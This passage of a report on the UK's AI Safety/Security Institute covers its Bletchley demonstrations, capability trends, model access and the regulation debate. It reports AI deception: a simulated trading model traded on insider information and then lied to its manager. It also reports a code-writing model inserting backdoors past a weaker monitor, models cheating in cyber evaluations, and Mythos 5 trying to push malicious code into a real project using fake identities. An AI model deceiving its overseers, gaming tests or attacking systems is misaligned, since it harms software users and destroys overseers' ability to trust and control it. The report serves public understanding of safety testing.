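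The Institute also wrote that the agent needed minimal human intervention. In the published run, GPT-4 refused to continue ten times, at about 6 per cent of its steps, and the human overseers overrode each refusal. They had good reason to, because they were testing the model's abilities rather than its willingness. But an ordinary user would have had to overcome those refusals, and anyone judging the danger in 2023 needed to know about them.

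Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from able to survive unaided, but warned that this offered little reassurance, because better software around the same model, or further training, might produce a more capable agent. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version that OpenAI had given to outside testers, although OpenAI's further training had aimed to make it less harmful as well as more helpful. This complicates pre-deployment testing, because the model that evaluators examine may be weaker than the one the public receives.

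To test behaviour rather than ability, Apollo Research built a text-only simulation in which a language model managed a share portfolio for a fictional company. The model had information that insider trading was illegal. One "employee" then warned it that poor results might bankrupt the company, and a "colleague" passed on a tip about a merger that would sharply raise a share price. The model bought the shares 70 per cent of the time. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it often lied, after writing in a private notepad that it was better not to admit to insider trading.

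The 70 per cent figure comes from a scenario that researchers wrote to tempt the model. The AI Safety Institute called it a demonstration of a single example and drew no conclusion about how often a model would behave this way in a real company. It also gave no figure for the same trader without the threat of bankruptcy, which would have shown how much the pressure mattered. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a model can deceive its user without being asked to.

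Redwood Research tested whether people could catch such behaviour by setting one model to watch another. A highly capable model wrote code and deliberately inserted weaknesses, and a less capable model searched for them. The less capable model missed them about half the time. This matters because humans may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do, and an older, more trusted model is an obvious choice to help them. However, this was another simplified experiment, and its result alone does not establish how well a more carefully designed monitor would do.

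### Demonstrations or evidence

Two days before the summit, Hogarth predicted "the most compelling and nuanced presentations of frontier AI risks" by any government so far. He called them the first results of a research programme, and wrote of contributing to an "empirical foundation" for judgements about AI. In February the Institute described the work more modestly, saying that its purpose had been to show a broad audience what current systems could do and give some idea of what might come next, rather than to present "robust evaluations research".

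The Institute's description fits the studies better. Most showed that something could happen, but few measured how often it would happen or how much difference it would make. This was probably enough for ministers deciding whether the state should test advanced models at all. A model's deceptive answer about a share purchase, even once in a simulation, is a reason to look further. But the findings would have been a poor basis for deciding whether a company should release a particular model, and the Institute did not present them as one.

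The choice of demonstrations also matters, because Hogarth hoped they would raise awareness and persuade governments to act together, and people with that aim naturally choose striking cases. The February summaries did include less striking results: search engines often did as well as the models, the models were frequently wrong, and agents regularly got stuck. It is unclear how much of this delegates heard in ten minutes.

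Hogarth argued more broadly that models were improving too fast for governments to wait for better studies. The Bletchley results gave this claim limited support, mainly through the microbiology scores. Later tests have supported it much more strongly.

### The same abilities three years on

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 brings together two years of tests on more than 30 models. Several of its measures begin in 2023 and cover abilities similar to those demonstrated at Bletchley.

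| Test | Best models, 2023 | Best models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% success | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a human expert an hour or more | under 5% | over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | under 5% | over 60% |

The later biology tests included a human comparison, which the 101 questions had lacked. On a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent. Models passed that score at the start of 2024 and by 2025 scored roughly 61 per cent, about 1.6 times the human score.

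The Institute had also run the kind of study that was missing in 2023. It asked people without scientific training to write instructions for a virology experiment, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of producing workable instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not probabilities, so if one in five people had succeeded with the internet alone, for instance, a little over half would have succeeded with a model. This large effect settles the earlier uncertainty about whether a model helps more than web search for this one task, though writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out.

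Safeguards had improved unevenly. The Institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but an expert needed more than seven hours to do this with one model, compared with ten minutes for another released six months earlier.

The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explained that staff had until then mainly shared results inside government and with AI companies. The December publication did not name the models behind its results either, so the public could follow the trend but not compare companies.

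Cyber abilities advanced fastest in 2026. The Institute measures them by the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that staff had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February, and that two newer models then beat that trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test had become too easy to measure the best models properly.

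The Institute therefore came to rely more on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack through a long chain of steps. In December 2025 models still struggled with the later stages. By May 2026 an updated Mythos Preview had completed one range in six of ten attempts and a second in three of ten. However, both networks were small and undefended, and the model began with a foothold inside.

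Staff then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). By comparison, METR's agents had failed to create a usable Bitcoin wallet three years earlier.

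Some of the old limits remain. The Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and Thesis9 noted that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows what the model can do without its safeguards, and much less about what a customer could do with the public version against a company that was monitoring its network. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

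Apollo's simulated trader had raised the question of whether models would deceive people outside a scripted scene. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute said it still had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves or deliberately underperforming of their own accord. It had searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for deliberate underperformance, although in a few cases models had noticed the test and acted differently. According to the Institute's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project in July 2026, during a cyber test with open internet access and some safeguards off. It used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed and caused no known harm. The Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with tighter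 limits on internet access and staff able to monitor tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

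## Access to models, the Bletchley summit and the change into the Institute

The Taskforce depended on developers' consent to test their models, and Rishi Sunak secured a first promise of access before it had a chair. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and wanted to know why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three agreed to let the government test their latest models before release, a promise no other government had. On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that they would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

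### What "access" turned out to mean

Officials had negotiated the phrase "early or priority access" with the companies but had not settled the technical terms. The word "or" left the kind of access unclear. Early access would let the government see a model before customers did, whereas priority access might mean only being among the first to use it once it was on sale. It was also unclear where the tests would run. On secure government machines, specialists could ask a model about nuclear secrets or biological weapons without the company watching. If the company instead sent a link to a model on its own computers, its employees could watch.

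The government asked the companies for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model without the developer, and can study its inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting their systems from theft by hostile states and others. Giving them to one government would also make it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon decided that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and dropped the request. They conceded in private that asking had been a mistake, and concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them.

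The two sides then had to settle who could see the tests. Some researchers worried that if a company knew the government's questions, it could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers would not enter classified information and would use substitutes instead. Geoffrey Irving explained to TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

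This compromise weakens but does not defeat Hogarth's case for a state tester with access to secrets. Testers could still use secret knowledge to choose questions and mark answers, but they could not enter it into the model directly. The government also had to trust the companies about the logs, because the tests ran on the companies' servers.

In September 2023 Hogarth would not tell TIME what kind of access, if any, the government had secured. Going without the weights probably made little difference at that stage, since even in January 2025 the Institute lacked the expertise and equipment to study them. By then, however, Irving said that evaluations could not confidently rule out every risk, and that some of the experiments that would give more confidence were possible only inside the companies. He said the Institute would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need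 them.

### The promise at Bletchley

The Taskforce gave the opening demonstrations at the Bletchley summit. Its vice chair, Matt Clifford, and Jonathan Black, the Prime Minister's other representative, held the early talks with other countries and AI companies, according to the UK government's statement of its aims for the summit. Twenty-eight signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Hogarth wrote that they agreed in the declaration that AI "poses significant risks".

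Leaders discussed testing on the second afternoon, in a smaller session. China was not on the list of participants. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Hogarth counted nine companies. The official list has ten, but it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's outcomes, was not binding. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments planned to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and all participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. The statement set no date for companies to provide models, no penalty for refusing and no minimum time for testing. No company undertook to delay a release because of a bad test result.

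The wording was also less favourable to Britain than it might appear, because it gave the US government a better claim than the British government to examine most of the models. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside bodies evaluate models "developed within their countries", and nearly all the companies in the session were American. Mistral was French, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belonged to an American group. Countries where a model would only be sold remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, and could hope to receive other governments' test results where sharing was safe and appropriate.

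Ministers and officials described the outcome in firmer terms. In the chair's summit statement, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" before release, and its closing press release announced a "ground-breaking plan". By February 2024 Hogarth was writing that companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release. In May Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said in a statement republished by Wired-Gov that developers had agreed they "would submit new models" to the Institute, which was more than the companies had promised. At the summit itself, a roundtable led by Michelle Donelan had concluded that company safety policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace the need for governments to regulate, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Ministers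 published that document as hosts, not as a statement of their own policy.

Countries at the summit also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, which needed no company's permission. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, already one of the Taskforce's advisers, to chair the writing group, and the Institute provided the secretariat. The report was to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI without making policy recommendations. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN discussed the project in January 2024, and an interim version appeared in May as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The Institute compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Like that panel's work, it could set out where scientists disagreed, but it could not replace direct tests of models that nobody outside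 the company had seen, because it drew only on existing research.

### Who was in the room

On 30 October more than 100 organisations sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, which campaigns on data governance, coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. In Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), the organisers complained that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They objected to the guest list and thought the summit focused too much on remote dangers from systems whose makers were now trying to shape the rules. Their own examples of harm were people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan.

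Some of the signatories had worked on AI policy. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, who had collected ideas for the Taskforce, alongside Amnesty International and several large union federations.

The government had mostly answered the letter before it appeared. Clifford had said the event was "narrowly focused on frontier risk" and would have about 100 guests, Tech Monitor reported. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said nobody needed to lose sleep over the most extreme risks at present, but governments had to look at them because the consequences would be so serious. He also defended his decision not to legislate quickly, asking how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". After the summit, Clifford told MPs that its agenda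 had included bias, discrimination, electoral interference and misinformation, which he regarded as dimensions of safety, according to the UK Parliament transcript of 8 November.

This reply is fair on the subject matter. One roundtable dealt with harm to society, and its participants described some of these harms as an existential threat to democracy and human rights. They also wanted governments to put citizens on their advisory boards. The reply is weaker on the guest list. The government's final list included 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from the technology industry, and even a critic, Jack Stilgoe, told PoliticsHome that there had been "some listening". But the 46 included universities as well as campaigners, and the TUC complained that the government had left unions out. Some of the civil society groups that attended called for regulation of well-established harms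 in their own statement, which the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* reproduces. Companies had been asked to cooperate on testing, but the people in the letter's examples had no comparable part in deciding what the tests should cover.

### The Institute's terms

Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech of 26 October, a week before it replaced the Taskforce. The Taskforce's researchers became the Institute's first staff. Hogarth remained chair, the advisory board stayed, and the testing continued. The rest of the original remit remained in DSIT.

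The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, if the Institute could show it still needed the money. This let the researchers plan further ahead than the Taskforce could. The Institute would also have priority use of a £300 million network of supercomputers. In May 2026, the New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million, when the equivalent American body was due to receive about $10 million for the year.

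Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told Baroness Stowell that the Institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. Ministers also made clear that its evaluations would not designate any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for deciding whether a company released one. There was a sound scientific reason not to designate systems as safe, because a test can find a dangerous ability but cannot prove that none exists. The limit on release decisions was a political choice. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, nevertheless presented the Institute as a way to stop developers "marking their own homework", although developers could still ignore its findings.

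In June the companies had pledged to give the Taskforce access to their models, so ministers wrote in the founding paper only that they would "seek" the same access for the Institute. They also hoped that companies would act when governments identified a risk.

The Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The new name fitted its work on weapons and cyber-attacks, although the founding paper had used "AI security" more narrowly, to mean protecting AI systems themselves from attack or theft. The change brought no new legal powers. That July, when a member of Parliament asked whether ministers planned to grant any, the minister, Clark (2025), answered in *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". This left a gap for unreleased models, which have no ordinary users for a regulator to protect.

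### Cooperation tested

One argument for voluntary access is that most of the leading companies are outside British jurisdiction, and Parliament cannot easily compel a firm in San Francisco to give testers access to its models. A company that trusts the testers may also show them more than a law would require and fix the problems they find. The Institute's staff say that after they break through a model's safeguards, its developer tries to fix the weakness and reports back. On this view, a confrontation over legal rights would endanger a relationship that already produces results.

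Critics answer that a tester who depends on the companies' goodwill has to protect it. Irving came close to conceding this in 2025, when he told TIME that the Institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that such a relationship was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". The companies decide which models to offer, when, and in what form, and they can withdraw without breaking any rule.

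At first the system produced more access than its wording required, though slowly. Hogarth reported on 5 February 2024 that pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of models before release, had begun. By May the Institute was describing one completed pre-deployment test. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, but TIME could confirm only that it had tested at least three of them before public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI Security Institute's total of over 30 models by December 2025 did not separate those tested before release from those tested afterwards. The totals are therefore good evidence that the Institute was busy, but only moderate evidence that the Bletchley promise was working.

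In May 2024, according to Computer Weekly, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were worried by Politico reports that the Institute had failed to get access to some models before release. They wanted the next government to name developers that did not submit their models. This would have been a mild sanction, but it could still have lost the Institute some goodwill.

It is harder still to tell whether the tests made models safer. The Institute often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Those are reasonable grounds for withholding dangerous instructions or trade secrets, but less convincing ones for not saying whether a company fixed a serious fault. In May 2026 the Institute's researchers still received no information about how developers trained the leading models, which made it much harder to find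 out why the models behaved as they did.

The best evidence for cooperation came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave the Institute its new Mythos model for safety testing sooner than any British law could have required. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and the Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it. The Institute published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

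Five months later the arrangement failed for a reason that neither side of the argument had stressed. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until American officials had tested them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the Institute its Mythos 5.1 model. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, the request also covered models that the two firms launched on 22 September, and this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

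The Trump administration reversed the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October. The brief interruption showed that good relations with the companies were not enough to keep British access, which also depended on the US government. A British statute might not have been enough either, since a company that had to choose between the two governments would probably obey its own.

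### A bill that has not arrived

Labour won the 2024 election having promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Later that year Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, said that the voluntary agreements were working but needed legal force. He planned to present a bill in that parliamentary session. Tech Monitor reported that it would turn the agreements into law and make the Institute an arm's-length body, independent of DSIT. By May 2026 there was still no bill, and the King's Speech of 13 May, which set out the government's plans for legislation, did not include one (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

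A week after the speech, an MP told ministers that voluntary commitments were insufficient. The minister cited existing rules on the use of AI and new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Neither would require a developer to let the Institute examine an unreleased model.

In October the government tried a different route, proposing a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes such a clause, Britain will have a legal claim to access without a separate AI bill, though it would still have to enforce it against firms abroad.

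On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the Institute's work as "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents or action when official and company assessments differed. The ten gaps it identified included the lack of statutory powers to access models and of any power to restrict or halt their deployment. The second gap is arguably more important, because with access alone the Institute could find a danger but do nothing about it.

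Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, was unpersuaded. In December he told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). A medium-sized market does face that risk, but the Institute had already lost access to new models in September, when no such law was in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026).
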